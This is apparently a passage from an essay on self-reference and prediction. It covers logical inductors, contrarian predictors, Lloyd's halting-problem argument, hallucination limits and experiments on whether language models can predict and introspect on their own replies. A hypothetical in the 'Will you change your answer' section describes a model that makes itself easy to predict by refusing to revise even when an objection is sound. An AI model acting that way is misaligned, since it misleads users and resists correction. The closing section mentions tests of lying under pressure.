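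A logical inductor that reasons about Peano arithmetic also avoids the mistake of Smullyan's type 4 visitor. For any length we can compute, it becomes nearly certain that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than that length, provided that none exists. But its credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it has no proof of a contradiction of any length, stays strictly between 0 and 1, however long the inductor runs.

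Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such programs exist by constructing one, again using Brouwer's theorem. Each day, the program calculates how a single trader that combines the strategies of many others would respond to possible prices. It raises the price of any share the trader would buy and lowers the price of any share the trader would sell. If the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some prices need no adjustment. At these prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The program finds fractions close enough to these prices that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*, or a dollar in total.

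The continuity requirement prevents a paradox. If a trader could buy B at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, no price would stop him from trading. A continuous trader has to reduce his purchases gradually as the price approaches 50 cents, so at some price he neither buys nor sells.

### Less than 80% at ten o'clock

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence for each day that states that its own price on that day is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price a logical inductor gives each day's sentence on that day converges to 80 cents. For any other threshold *p* between 0 and 1, the prices converge to *p*.

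They illustrate this with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. He asks for your credence in the claim "You will assign this claim less than 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow." If you are 95% confident tonight and expect to stay that way, you should expect the scanner to find the claim false, so your confidence should fall. If it falls to 30% and you expect it to stay there, the claim looks certain to be true, so your confidence should rise again. As ten o'clock approaches, these corrections push you towards 80%, until you can no longer tell which side of it you will be on.

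At ten o'clock your credence in the claim might be 79.999% or 80.001%, and the scanner will show which. Since your credence is about 80%, you think the scanner is about 80% likely to find you just below the line. For a logical inductor, the traders enforce this. If they could tell that the day's sentence was true more than 80% of the time, they would make money by buying it at about 80 cents, or by selling it if it was true less often. Over the whole sequence of days, the proportion of true sentences therefore keeps returning as close to 80% as we like.

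Alice's stable credence was 0.794 for a similar reason, but her boss's imperfect judgment made her promotion a matter of chance. Nothing about the scanner is random, and anyone who later calculates the exact price for the day can say whether the sentence was true. The uncertainty comes from the limits of the program's self-knowledge. A logical inductor learns to recognise whether one of its prices lies in a certain range, though it can be unsure when the price is near the edge. The margin in which it can be unsure shrinks towards zero as the days pass. This behaviour is close to the principle of Christiano and colleagues, but a computer can achieve it.

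### Trusting one's later beliefs

If a coherent reasoner knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet was the murderer, she is already convinced today. More generally, her present credence equals the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to satisfy this condition too, even though its credences change through calculation as well as evidence.

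Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that matching one's current credence to the average credence one expects to have later is a weak form of trust. Suppose Anna has credence 0.5 in a claim. She expects that tomorrow she will be certain it is false if it is true, and certain it is true if it is false. Her average expected credence is still 0.5, so she meets the condition even though she expects to be completely wrong.

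Their *self-trust theorem* rules this out for logical inductors. Roughly, it states that

P_now(S, given that P_later(S) > *p*) is at least about *p*.

If a logical inductor learns that it will later be more than 95% confident in a claim, it becomes at least about 95% confident in the claim now. By contrast, Löb's theorem implies that a consistent proof system can prove "if this claim is provable in the system, it is true" only for claims that it also proves.

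Read literally, the formula is false for liar-like sentences, and it should be. Let S be "My later credence in S will be below 0.5." If Anna learns that her later credence will be 0.5 or more, she can deduce that S is false, so her present credence in S should be 0. Anna is now a bystander to her later self, like the bystander who could correctly answer the question about Jack's reply. She should generally trust her later beliefs, but not her later belief about S.

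The exact theorem allows for this by blurring the information about the later credence. The program conditions on a quantity that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the later credence moves through a narrow range just above *p*, rather than on whether the later credence is above *p*. If we tell a logical inductor that its later credence in S will be exactly 0.5, its present credence in S will be very low, but if we tell it only that its later credence will be extremely close to 0.5, its present credence will be roughly 0.5.

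These results describe what happens in the long run. For any margin around 80%, the price of each day's sentence eventually stays within it, but there is no useful limit on how long that takes. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the first such sentence a program evaluates, or about a person whose friend asks the question only once. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it is hard to say whether the program will have accurate beliefs about its own credence in a particular sentence on a particular day, because it may not have learned the pattern yet. They also describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it uses computing time inefficiently. The algorithm also makes no decisions, even about which questions deserve more thought.

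## Why a reasoner cannot always predict its own decisions

The friend with the brain scanner asked about your credence at ten o'clock. If he instead used the scanner to predict what you will do then, and told you his prediction, you could prove him wrong by doing something else. A machine with one simple circuit can do the same, so this ability is not a special human freedom.

### The contrarian

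A *contrarian* is a reasoner built to do the opposite of any prediction announced to it. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes one, roughly following an example by the philosopher Richard Holton. A box has a red lamp and a blue lamp, and exactly one will light at noon. A superintelligent predictor knows the laws of physics and every detail of the box, and has as much computing power as it needs. At 11:59 it must press a red or a blue button to predict which lamp will light. A circuit detects which button was pressed and lights the other lamp at noon.

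An *announced prediction* is one that the predicted reasoner learns before acting, as the box does through its buttons. Whichever button the predictor presses, the prediction is false. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) reduce the problem to two equations. If P is the prediction and A is the action, the predictor needs P = A, but the circuit ensures that A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, the same equation as for the liar sentence and Anna's no-question.

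Nothing about the box is random. Suppose a bystander works out that the predictor will press the blue button. She writes "red" on a piece of paper and puts it in her pocket. At noon her prediction turns out to be right, because she did not announce it.

The predictor may know as much as she does. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that it will make some default prediction, such as blue, if it cannot find a correct one. It can then work out that it will press the blue button and that the red lamp will light. This knowledge doesn't help, because pressing the red button would make the blue lamp light instead. Anna was in a similar position when she knew she would stay silent but couldn't truthfully say so in time.

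Other boxes are easier to predict. A *follower* lights whichever lamp the predictor announces, and an *indifferent* box always lights the red one.

| Box | Lamp after "red" | Lamp after "blue" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | blue | red | none |
| Follower | red | blue | both |
| Indifferent | red | red | "red" |

The question "Which lamp will light?" is therefore paradoxical for a predictor facing the contrarian box, underdetermined with the follower, and determinate with the indifferent box. All three boxes are equally mechanical and differ only in how their behaviour depends on the announcement.

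### From computers to people

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical predictor could predict all of its own future. As Rummens and Cuypers summarise them, two of his three arguments are about the predictor's limited ability to describe its own activity and store enough information about itself. The third uses Gödel's theorems. Suppose a computer must report at noon whether the information it then holds is consistent. Popper suggested that because it cannot settle that question, it also cannot predict in the morning whether it will answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that we could build the computer to print an error message whenever it meets a mathematical question. Printing the message is a physical event that is easy to predict.

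Predicting something else can turn into predicting oneself. According to Takács, Popper also observed that once a system gets information about its predictor, the system's behaviour depends on what the predictor does. For example, if the predictor's choice of button determines which lamp will light, it must know which button it will press to predict the lamp.

The British brain scientist Donald MacKay applied similar ideas to people. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagined a scientist who knows everything about how your brain works and shows you a description of it. If the description gives your breathing rate, the excitement of reading it may change the rate. But the scientist can allow for this and write down a rate that will be correct once you have read it. MacKay thought this could not work for the part of your brain that is waiting to receive the description, because whatever the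 scientist writes will change that part.

MacKay concluded that such a description is not "the truth", even if it is accurate while the scientist keeps it secret. In his view, the truth is something anyone would be right to believe, and you would be wrong to believe this description. Rummens and Cuypers object that on this view no statement about a person's future actions would be true or false. It seems better to call the description a blindspot. Like Moore's sentence about the rain, it can be true even though one particular person would be wrong to believe it. MacKay's argument also applies only to detailed descriptions of the brain, so it does not show that an announced prediction of a decision must fail. Reading that you will order soup would change your brain, but you could still order soup.

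In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) tried to show that a person can defeat a prediction even if nobody announces it to him. He noticed that people often reveal their predictions by what they do. An insurance agent who refuses to cover a bad driver against collisions shows that he expects another accident, and the driver may take more care as a result. Scriven then considered a contrarian who has no such clue, but who knows what data the predictor has and can work out the prediction from them before he has to choose.

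1. Suppose that the data are true and imply that he will choose a certain option.
2. He can work this out, so he knows what the predictor will predict.
3. He chooses another option, so the data implied something false and cannot all have been true.

Scriven concluded that no set of true data, however complete, can imply a prediction of this person's choice. He thought this more serious than the familiar problem of predictions that fail once people hear them, because a predictor can usually avoid that problem by keeping the prediction secret, whereas here no prediction can be made at all.

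Scriven used an experiment on himself to answer the objection that a person would have to do what we predicted if we really knew everything about him. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an omniscient psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied at least one prediction the psychologist would have made. This shows that he can defy any prediction he hears, though the box with two lamps can do that too.

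Even a successful contrarian cannot always prove every predictor wrong. If he must choose between two lamps and two predictors name different ones, one of them must be right. Scriven notes that, in general, a contrarian with n options can prove wrong at most n − 1 predictors who each name a different option.

### Who finishes calculating?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven's argument needs both the predictor and the contrarian, whom they call the avoider, to finish their calculations. If the predictor doesn't finish, his failure shows only that he ran out of time. The avoider has to finish to know which prediction to defy. But each is calculating what the other will do, so the amount of work each needs depends on how much the other does.

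Suppose that the predictor and the avoider must each take more steps than the other to finish. If the predictor can take 1,000 steps and the avoider only 900, the predictor finishes and the avoider never learns the prediction, so it comes true. If the avoider can take 1,100 steps instead, the predictor does not finish and has to guess. No pair of step limits allows both to finish. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that such a pair always exists the *Compatibility Premise*, and find no reason to accept it.

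Lewis and Richardson grant that for every predictor there could be an avoider who escapes that predictor, but it does not follow that a single avoider could escape every predictor. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion. Lewis and Richardson think the two claims are easy to confuse because we naturally say that both the predictor and the avoider "can in principle" do enough calculation.

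Giving the avoider unlimited time doesn't help, because the predictor could have unlimited time too. If either of them finished, the other could eventually finish, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, both must go on calculating forever, and Lewis and Richardson deny that anyone could do that even in principle.

This objection is convincing against a contrarian who has to work out a secret prediction, but it doesn't apply to the box with two lamps. The box only has to detect which button was pressed and light the other lamp, and the minute between 11:59 and noon is ample time for that. Rummens and Cuypers insist on such a gap because a prediction made too late for the other side to react would hardly be a prediction. A simple circuit can therefore defeat every predictor, but only if the predictor has to announce its prediction, which is the condition Scriven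 had hoped to remove.

### Determinism without predictability

A universe is deterministic if its laws and its state at one time fix its state at every later time. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish two kinds of predictability in such a universe. *External predictability* means that an observer outside the universe who knew its laws and starting state perfectly could predict everything in it. *Embedded predictability* means that something inside the universe could do so. They argue that determinism implies external predictability but not embedded predictability.

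They explain the difference by counting equations. Let P be the button the predictor presses, A the lamp that lights, and P\* an outside observer's prediction.

| | Outside observer | Predictor inside |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the laws and starting state | P and A | P and A |
| Required for success | P\* = A | P = A |
| Values to find | P, A and P\* | P and A |

The outside observer has three equations for three values, since the laws fix the inside predictor's prediction P and the action A, and the observer's own prediction P\* can equal A whatever A is. The predictor inside has three equations for only two values. The laws fix both P and A, so the requirement that they be equal is an extra condition that may fail. For example, if the default button is blue, then P is blue and A is red, and the outside observer correctly predicts red.

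Predictors inside the world still often succeed. Astronomers can predict where Jupiter will be because their calculations have no noticeable effect on its orbit. The bystander with the paper in her pocket was inside the world too. But a predictor inside the world has no guarantee that it can predict everything, since it can never be completely cut off from the things it predicts. Rummens and Cuypers allow that someone might read a complete and correct book about his own life without making it false. Every passage that influenced him would have to describe what he did after reading it, which they consider possible but a "quirky exception".

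Takács claims that the paradox refutes what Popper called scientific determinism, the doctrine that science could in principle calculate every event exactly in advance from laws and earlier conditions. The box refutes this doctrine if the calculation has to take place inside the world and the predictor has to announce the result. It does not show that the laws and the past leave the future open. The argument even relies on the circuit working in a law-like way, since an unreliable circuit might sometimes light the lamp that the predictor had announced. Takács knows that the doctrine is stronger than ordinary determinism, so the disagreement is partly about which of the two should be called determinism.

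Takács also objects that Rummens and Cuypers overlook a predictor who predicts himself. If Peter's brain works like a computer and he reads on a monitor what he is going to decide, reading this changes his brain, so the prediction may no longer be correct. If he corrects it and reads the new version, his brain changes again. This is MacKay's argument without the scientist, and it has the same weakness. A change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If he reads that he will vote for the party he has always liked, he may well do so. Takács needs a further premise to show that a self-prediction must fail, since the argument shows only that it can.

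The dispute matters to Takács because, on this account, free will requires that no predictor could calculate our actions in advance. Rummens and Cuypers disagree. If someone predicts you will help your neighbour mend his shed, and you see no good reason not to, your help is no less free because the prediction comes true. Being unpredictable isn't enough for freedom either, because a machine programmed to defy predictions would be unpredictable but not free.

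Takács sides with the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who argues that a predictor could be wrong even if it stood outside the universe. If the predictor uses a step-by-step method that a machine inside the universe can also run, the machine can work out the prediction and do the opposite. Gijsbers traces this to a theorem by the mathematician Alan Turing, which also shows what happens when neither side runs out of time.

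### Deciders that may never answer

Turing's theorem concerns the *halting problem*, the task of telling whether a given program will stop or run for ever. In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Lloyd (2013) applies the theorem to decisions. He treats a *decider* as a program that receives a question and answers "yes", answers "no" or never answers. He asks whether a single program could predict what every decider will do.

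Suppose there is a program, the Predictor, that takes any decider and any question and correctly reports whether the decider will answer "yes", answer "no" or never answer. Deciders and questions are both finite texts, so we can number them. We write a contrarian decider that works as follows.

1. When it receives question number *n*, it asks the Predictor what decider number *n* will do with question number *n*.
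2. If the Predictor reports "yes", it says "no".
3. If the Predictor reports "no" or "never answers", it says "yes".

The contrarian is a decider, so it has a number, say 12. Suppose it receives question 12. It answers "no" if the Predictor reports that decider 12 will answer "yes", and it answers "yes" if the Predictor reports anything else. Every possible report is false, so no such Predictor exists. Any program meant to predict all deciders must sometimes give a wrong report or none at all.

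This agrees with Lewis and Richardson, because the proof builds a different contrarian for each predictor. It also shows what happens in their contest if the predictor never makes a false report. The contrarian runs the predictor's program to get a prediction of its own action. It would do the opposite of whatever the program reported, so the program never reports anything and the contrarian waits forever.

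Lloyd applies the result to a decider that can simulate any program, including itself. When asked about its own future decisions, it must sometimes answer wrongly or fail to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". He adds that no method can sort all decisions in advance into the predictable and the unpredictable. Many individual decisions remain easy to predict, and Lloyd says that better algorithms can keep lowering the failure rate.

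### Deciders with a deadline

Most real decisions have a deadline. In Lloyd's example, a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain moment has to fight. If we count no answer by the deadline as "no", every such decision is computable, because we can run the decider until the deadline and check the result. This leaves open whether we can predict the decision faster than by running the decider.

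Let the deadline be *T* steps, where *T* may be larger for longer programs and questions. Imagine a table with a row for every decider and a column for every question. Each cell contains the answer that the row's decider gives to the column's question by the deadline. The corner of the table might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
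| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Contrarian | no | yes | no | yes |

The contrarian's row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal, so it differs from Decider 1 on question 1, from Decider 2 on question 2, and so on.

Suppose a general method could fill in any cell of the table within the deadline. The contrarian could use it to look up the answer on the diagonal and then reverse that answer. Ignoring the few steps the reversal takes, the contrarian would also meet the deadline, so it would have its own row in the table. In the column with the same number as that row, its answer would have to be the opposite of itself. This is impossible, so any general method must sometimes take longer than the deadline.

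A slower method can still fill in the whole table. In a 1965 proof that Lloyd adapts, the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that the contrarian's row can be calculated in roughly the square of the deadline, or about a million steps for a deadline of 1,000. Anyone who can spend longer on the problem than the contrarian does can therefore predict it perfectly.

The theorem is about the worst case for methods that must work for every decider. Lloyd goes further, writing that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must put in, on average, at least as much effort as we do, but his proof does not support this. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 deciders count to a million and then answer "yes", whatever the question. A method could recognise this kind of program in about ten steps and simulate only the remaining one in 1,000. If each simulation took a hundred million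 steps, the method would average about 100,000 steps, a tenth of the deciders' own average. It would still sometimes take much longer than a decider, as the theorem requires.

Lloyd illustrates the same point with a story about himself. He and his wife used to have lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time and feel that anything was possible. He always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would. She didn't need to simulate his deliberation, because she had seen him order the same dish before.

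The same objection applies to Lloyd's claim that simulating oneself takes longer than being oneself. A reasoner that predicts itself by a fully general method must sometimes take longer to predict a decision than to make it. But Lloyd could have predicted his lunch order from his past lunches, as his wife did. At the end of his paper, he proposes a test for whether a reasoner believes it has free will. Under this test, anyone who can reason and simulate itself must be lying if it claims it can predict its own decisions. A reasoner that claims it can predict all of them is at least mistaken, but the proofs don't rule out predicting most of the decisions it will actually face.

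### Forecasts that survive publication

Some predictions come true even though people react to them. Herbert Simon (1954) showed this for election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani showed it for economic forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Both proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

Suppose that 60% of voters would choose a candidate, Ms Berg, if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to help the underdog. For every percentage point by which the published forecast for Berg exceeds 50%, she loses a quarter of a point, and for every point by which it falls short of 50%, she gains a quarter of a point. If the forecast is *p*%, her actual share is therefore

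60 − 0.25(*p* − 50).

| Published forecast for Berg | Actual result for Berg |
|---|---|
| 60% | 57.5% |
| 57.5% | 58.125% |
| **58%** | **58%** |
| 50% | 60% |

A pollster who publishes the private figure of 60% will be wrong. To find the forecast that survives publication, we solve *p* = 60 − 0.25(*p* − 50), which gives *p* = 58. Voters still react to this forecast, but the pollster has already allowed for their reaction, as MacKay's scientist did for the breathing rate. (Voters come in whole numbers, so a forecast to the exact vote might be slightly off.)

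Scriven objected that real voters' reaction to a forecast might jump at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose Berg would get 60% of the vote, but 15% of the electorate desert her if a forecast says she will win. She then gets 45% after any forecast above 50% and 60% after any other, so no published forecast is correct. But if only 6% desert her, a forecast of 54% is correct, because she still has a majority without them. A jump therefore prevents a correct forecast only if enough voters react to the forecast.

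Later work on economic forecasts is also mixed. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that in most cases where public predictions of social events defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction exists. Brouwer's theorem does not show how common the exceptions are, because someone has to check whether people's reactions meet its conditions.

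The theorem also reveals a gap in one of Scriven's replies. He claimed that a contrarian can falsify predictions about percentages just as easily as predictions about single choices. If someone predicts that the contrarian will choose from the first half of his options *r*% of the time, he can do so (100 − *r*)% of the time. But if the prediction is 50%, this rule makes it true. To falsify every prediction, he needs a rule with a jump, such as always choosing from the first half if the prediction is 50% or less, and never doing so otherwise.

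When a person predicts her own behaviour, the prediction can change what she does. Suppose Anna relaxes when she expects to get a lot done, so that if she predicts she will write *p* pages today, she writes 12 − *p*/2. If she predicts 12 pages, she will be wrong because she will write only 6, but if she predicts 8, she will be right. She can also predict herself correctly if her prediction doesn't affect what she does, as with a firm habit, or if it helps bring about what it predicts, as with a promise she means to keep.

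Few people defy every prediction they hear. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that we defy predictions only under certain conditions, such as when we discover that someone is using one to manipulate us. They call this "take-it-or-leave-it control" and note that a deterministic creature could have it. An announced prediction about such a person can be correct as long as those conditions do not arise.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

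Researchers have also used diagonal arguments to set limits on language models, which are said to hallucinate when they state falsehoods as facts. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli define hallucination formally as any difference between a model's output and the correct output for a question. They then take a list of models that a program could generate and construct a set of correct answers that differs from each model's answers on at least one question.

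Suppose the four deciders in the table are language models, and the bottom row gives the correct answers instead of a contrarian's answers. Then Model 1 is wrong about question 1, Model 2 is wrong about question 2, and so on. A slightly more careful construction makes each model wrong about infinitely many questions.

The argument is valid, but the correct answers in it are chosen to make the models wrong. The correct answer to a question like "What is the capital of France?" does not depend on what any model outputs. Some natural questions do lead to the same result. Turing's theorem implies that no model that is itself a program can correctly say, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. But people rarely ask a language model whether arbitrary programs stop.

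A model that makes infinitely many errors may make them often or rarely. Suppose we number all possible questions, and one model is wrong about every even-numbered question while another is wrong only about questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Both are wrong infinitely often, so the theorem is true of both. Among the first billion questions, the first model makes 500 million errors and the second makes nine, and the second model's error rate keeps falling towards zero as we include more questions.

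The diagonal argument also doesn't apply to a finite set of questions, because there must always be another question on which to make the next model fail. For example, a table with 10,000 entries can give the correct sum of any two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a program that looks up those sums in the table will always be right.

The definition of hallucination matters too. If any departure from the correct output counts, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever the question has an answer. In the ordinary sense, a hallucination states a falsehood about the subject of the question, so "I don't know" is not one. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would be useless, but it would never hallucinate in this ordinary sense. Like Anna when she stays silent, it would avoid error by being incomplete. The theorem therefore rules out a model that answers every possible question correctly,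 but it does not show that every model must state falsehoods. How often a real model states falsehoods depends on its training, the questions people ask it and whether it declines to answer when unsure, so we can find out only by testing it.

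## Language models asked about their own future answers

A language model asked what it will say later can be wrong for two reasons. The question may have no answer that stays correct once the model gives it, or it may have an ordinary answer that the model does not know. We can explain the first with logic, but we need experiments to find out how common the second is.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one, usually with some randomness. The lengthened text becomes the model's input for the next step. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a series of choices, each of which creates a new state. Anything the model has written in a conversation, including a statement about itself, can therefore affect what it writes next. A separate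 run, such as a new conversation, starts without that text unless someone copies it in.

### Three kinds of request

| What the request is about | Example | Can the reply affect what it describes? |
|---|---|---|
| The reply the model is giving | "Will your reply to this message be 'no'?" | Yes, because it is what it describes |
| A later reply in the same conversation | "Will you change your answer if I object?" | Yes, because the model will read it |
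| A separate run with a different question | "Would you change your answer if another user objected?" | No |

A model that may reply only "yes" or "no" to the question in the top row is in Anna's position. A model that may write whole sentences can truthfully reply "It will be longer than that." Other questions about the present reply have several correct answers. If someone asks how many words the reply contains, "One", "Two words" and "There are three" are all correct. A model that has already written "This answer contains" can correctly finish with either "four" or "five words". It can't go back and change its opening, but many models write out reasoning before they reply and can try different replies there. The main practical danger may be the one Bae found, that a model reports a paradox where there is none.

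When a language model is asked to predict its own later reply, the prediction is an announced one, because the model can read it while writing that reply. A user can make the request paradoxical with a single instruction, such as "Predict whether your next message will begin with A or B, and then begin it with the other letter." A model that follows this instruction exactly makes its prediction false, like the box with two lamps, though a model that makes the prediction and ignores the rest of the instruction may well be right.

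A separate run never sees the prediction, so the question has a correct answer whatever the model predicts. If the model would change its answer in 30 out of 100 such runs, "about 30% of the time" is correct. The model may still answer wrongly, and Lloyd's results imply that no general method of self-prediction is always both right and quick, but the question itself doesn't rule out a correct reply.

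It matters that the separate run gets a different question. Suppose two copies of a model always give the same reply to the same words, and each is asked, "Will the other copy answer no?" Neither copy sees the other's reply, but because the replies must match, each copy is in effect being asked about its own present reply, and both "yes" and "no" would be false.

### "Will you change your answer if I object?"

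Suppose a model answers a factual question, and the user asks, "Will you change your answer if I object?" The model replies "I will" or "I won't", and the user objects. We could run this conversation thousands of times with each reply and count how often the model changes its answer. The table gives figures for two imaginary models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing after "I will" | 70% | 20% |
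| Chance of changing after "I won't" | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that "I will" comes true | 70% | 20% |
| Chance that "I won't" comes true | 90% | 10% |

Model A resembles the follower that lights whichever lamp the predictor announces. Either reply tends to come true for it, so the question is roughly underdetermined. For Model B, which is more like the contrarian, the question is roughly paradoxical because neither reply tends to come true. Both descriptions are approximate, since any of the four replies might come true on a particular occasion.

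An honest model would give a probability, but the stated probability becomes part of the conversation and can itself affect the model's later answer. We therefore need to know how each model reacts to stated probabilities as well as to "I will" and "I won't".

Suppose first that any figure above 50% has the same effect as "I will" and any figure below 50% has the same effect as "I won't". Model A can then honestly say "There is a 70% chance that I'll change it", or say the same with 10%. Model B can't honestly state any figure above or below 50%, because its chance of changing is 20% if it states a high figure and 90% if it states a low one.

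Now suppose instead that the effect grows evenly with the figure, from the effect of "I won't" at 0% to the effect of "I will" at 100%. If Model A states *p*%, its chance of changing is

10 + 0.6*p*,

which equals *p* when *p* = 25. If Model B states *p*%, its chance of changing is

90 − 0.7*p*,

which equals *p* when *p* is about 53. Each model then has exactly one honest figure. As with Alice's boss and the election forecasts, removing the jump gives even the contrary model a stable prediction.

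When no figure is stable, Model B can still truthfully answer, "If I said I would change it, I probably wouldn't, and if I said I wouldn't, I probably would." This remains true whatever happens next, because it concerns two replies that the model has not given. Both this answer and declining to answer avoid a false forecast, but either one leaves the user not knowing what to expect.

Model A has a subtler problem, because "I won't" comes true more often than "I will". A model that chose its reply only to predict itself accurately would say "I won't", then keep its original answer nine times out of ten, even when the user's objection was sound. The same worry arose with Carr's yoga teacher, since a reasoner can be right about itself by making itself easy to predict. The user would probably prefer the reply "I'll change it if you show me a mistake." This is closer to a promise than a forecast,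 and it is honest only if the model usually recognises its mistakes when someone points them out.

To give any of these honest replies, the model also needs some idea of the figures. One way to find them is to ask for the forecast in a separate run, where it cannot affect the conversation it is about. If Model B would change its answer 40% of the time when nobody had asked it for a forecast, a forecast of 40% made in a separate run is correct. The bystander with the paper in her pocket avoided the contrarian box in the same way. Experiments on self-prediction also use separate runs, so they test what models know about themselves without creating a paradox.

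### Models that predict themselves better than others do

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) began the modern experiments with *Looking Inward*. They defined introspection as acquiring knowledge that comes from a model's internal states and is neither contained in nor derived from its training data. They asked models to predict properties of their replies to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a reply would favour a short-term or a long-term option, and then checked each prediction by giving the model the prompt in a separate context.

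A model's correct prediction of its own reply is weak evidence of introspection, because someone who had studied its past replies might make the same prediction. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned (further trained) two models, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, on examples of Llama's behaviour and compared how well each predicted Llama's replies. Llama was correct 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o 31.8% of the time. If both had learned only from the examples, we might expect them to do about equally well.

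The method failed for long outputs. It also gave a model no advantage over another model in predicting whether it would switch its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Self-prediction scored 74.5%, and prediction by another model scored 76.5%. Of the tests, this one is closest to the worked example.

Naphade and colleagues looked for introspection without fine-tuning models to predict themselves. Their test, Introspect-Bench, contains 796 items in four tasks.

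- The model predicts a particular word of its reply to a prompt, from the first word to the tenth.
- The model predicts which of two options it will choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length.
- The model sees one of its replies and identifies which of five wordings of a question produced it.
- The model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word.

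Only the word and dilemma tasks are predictions of future answers. Naphade and colleagues did not let the models reason in writing before predicting, because a model could then write out its reply and read the answer from it. They found that models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty if there were no real advantage). Ten models scored between 38% and 60% on the word task. Nearly all of them scored over 90% with the clues, which left little room for any model to have an advantage.

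Naphade and colleagues consider their result on the dilemma task their most striking. They compared GPT-5.2's choice after long reasoning, its immediate choice without reasoning, and its prediction of what it would choose after reasoning. The prediction was much closer to the reasoned choice than the immediate choice was. They say this definitively shows that models have access to their own long-term behaviour.

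That conclusion seems too strong. When they examined a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking it for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma. They conjecture that this produces a more careful analysis, much as reasoning in writing would. If so, asking for a prediction may just have improved the model's thinking about the dilemma. A person asked to guess what she'd decide after a week's thought might also give a more considered answer, without knowing anything special about herself.

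### What counts as privileged access

Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for a way of knowing one's own mind that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger. You can usually just tell that you are hungry, whereas other people have to infer it from your expression, words or physical measurements.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states through a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The paper responds to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, whose weaker definition requires only that the model describe an internal state accurately and that the state help cause the description.

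To show why the weaker definition is not enough, Song and colleagues imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If the man reads it and reports that he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever helped cause it. But he hasn't introspected, since anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

Song and colleagues tested whether language models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Comşa and Shanahan had reported a model that correctly inferred its temperature from a sentence it had just written about elephants. Song and colleagues repeated this with four models from OpenAI and Google, but sometimes asked for a "factual" sentence and sometimes for a "crazy" one. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after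 a factual sentence, whatever the true setting. In a second test, the models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none did better than guessing. They seem to have been inferring the temperature from the text, and doing it badly.

This definition sets a demanding standard for predictions of future answers. A third party who can run the model can give it a short prompt and read the reply, which takes about as much work as asking for a prediction and is more reliable. Song and colleagues still cite the work of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged access, and it is certainly evidence that Llama used something GPT-4o lacked. By the strict definition, though, self-prediction would be most valuable when it saves work, as when a quick answer predicts the outcome of long reasoning or of a situation that is hard to set up.

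The comparison with other models has a further weakness. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or in how they learn. Each may then predict itself better than it predicts the other, even without introspection, because it resembles itself more. This objection applies more strongly to Introspect-Bench, where the other models had no training on the model they were predicting, than to Binder and colleagues' test, where GPT-4o was trained on Llama's behaviour.

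### Asking about "you" and asking about AI in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models' predictions got worse when the question no longer referred to the model itself. They used nine tests of behaviour, on topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using software tools. The twelve entries tested came from six laboratories. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar explicitly assume that asking a model about its behaviour does not influence that behaviour, so their questions are about separate runs.

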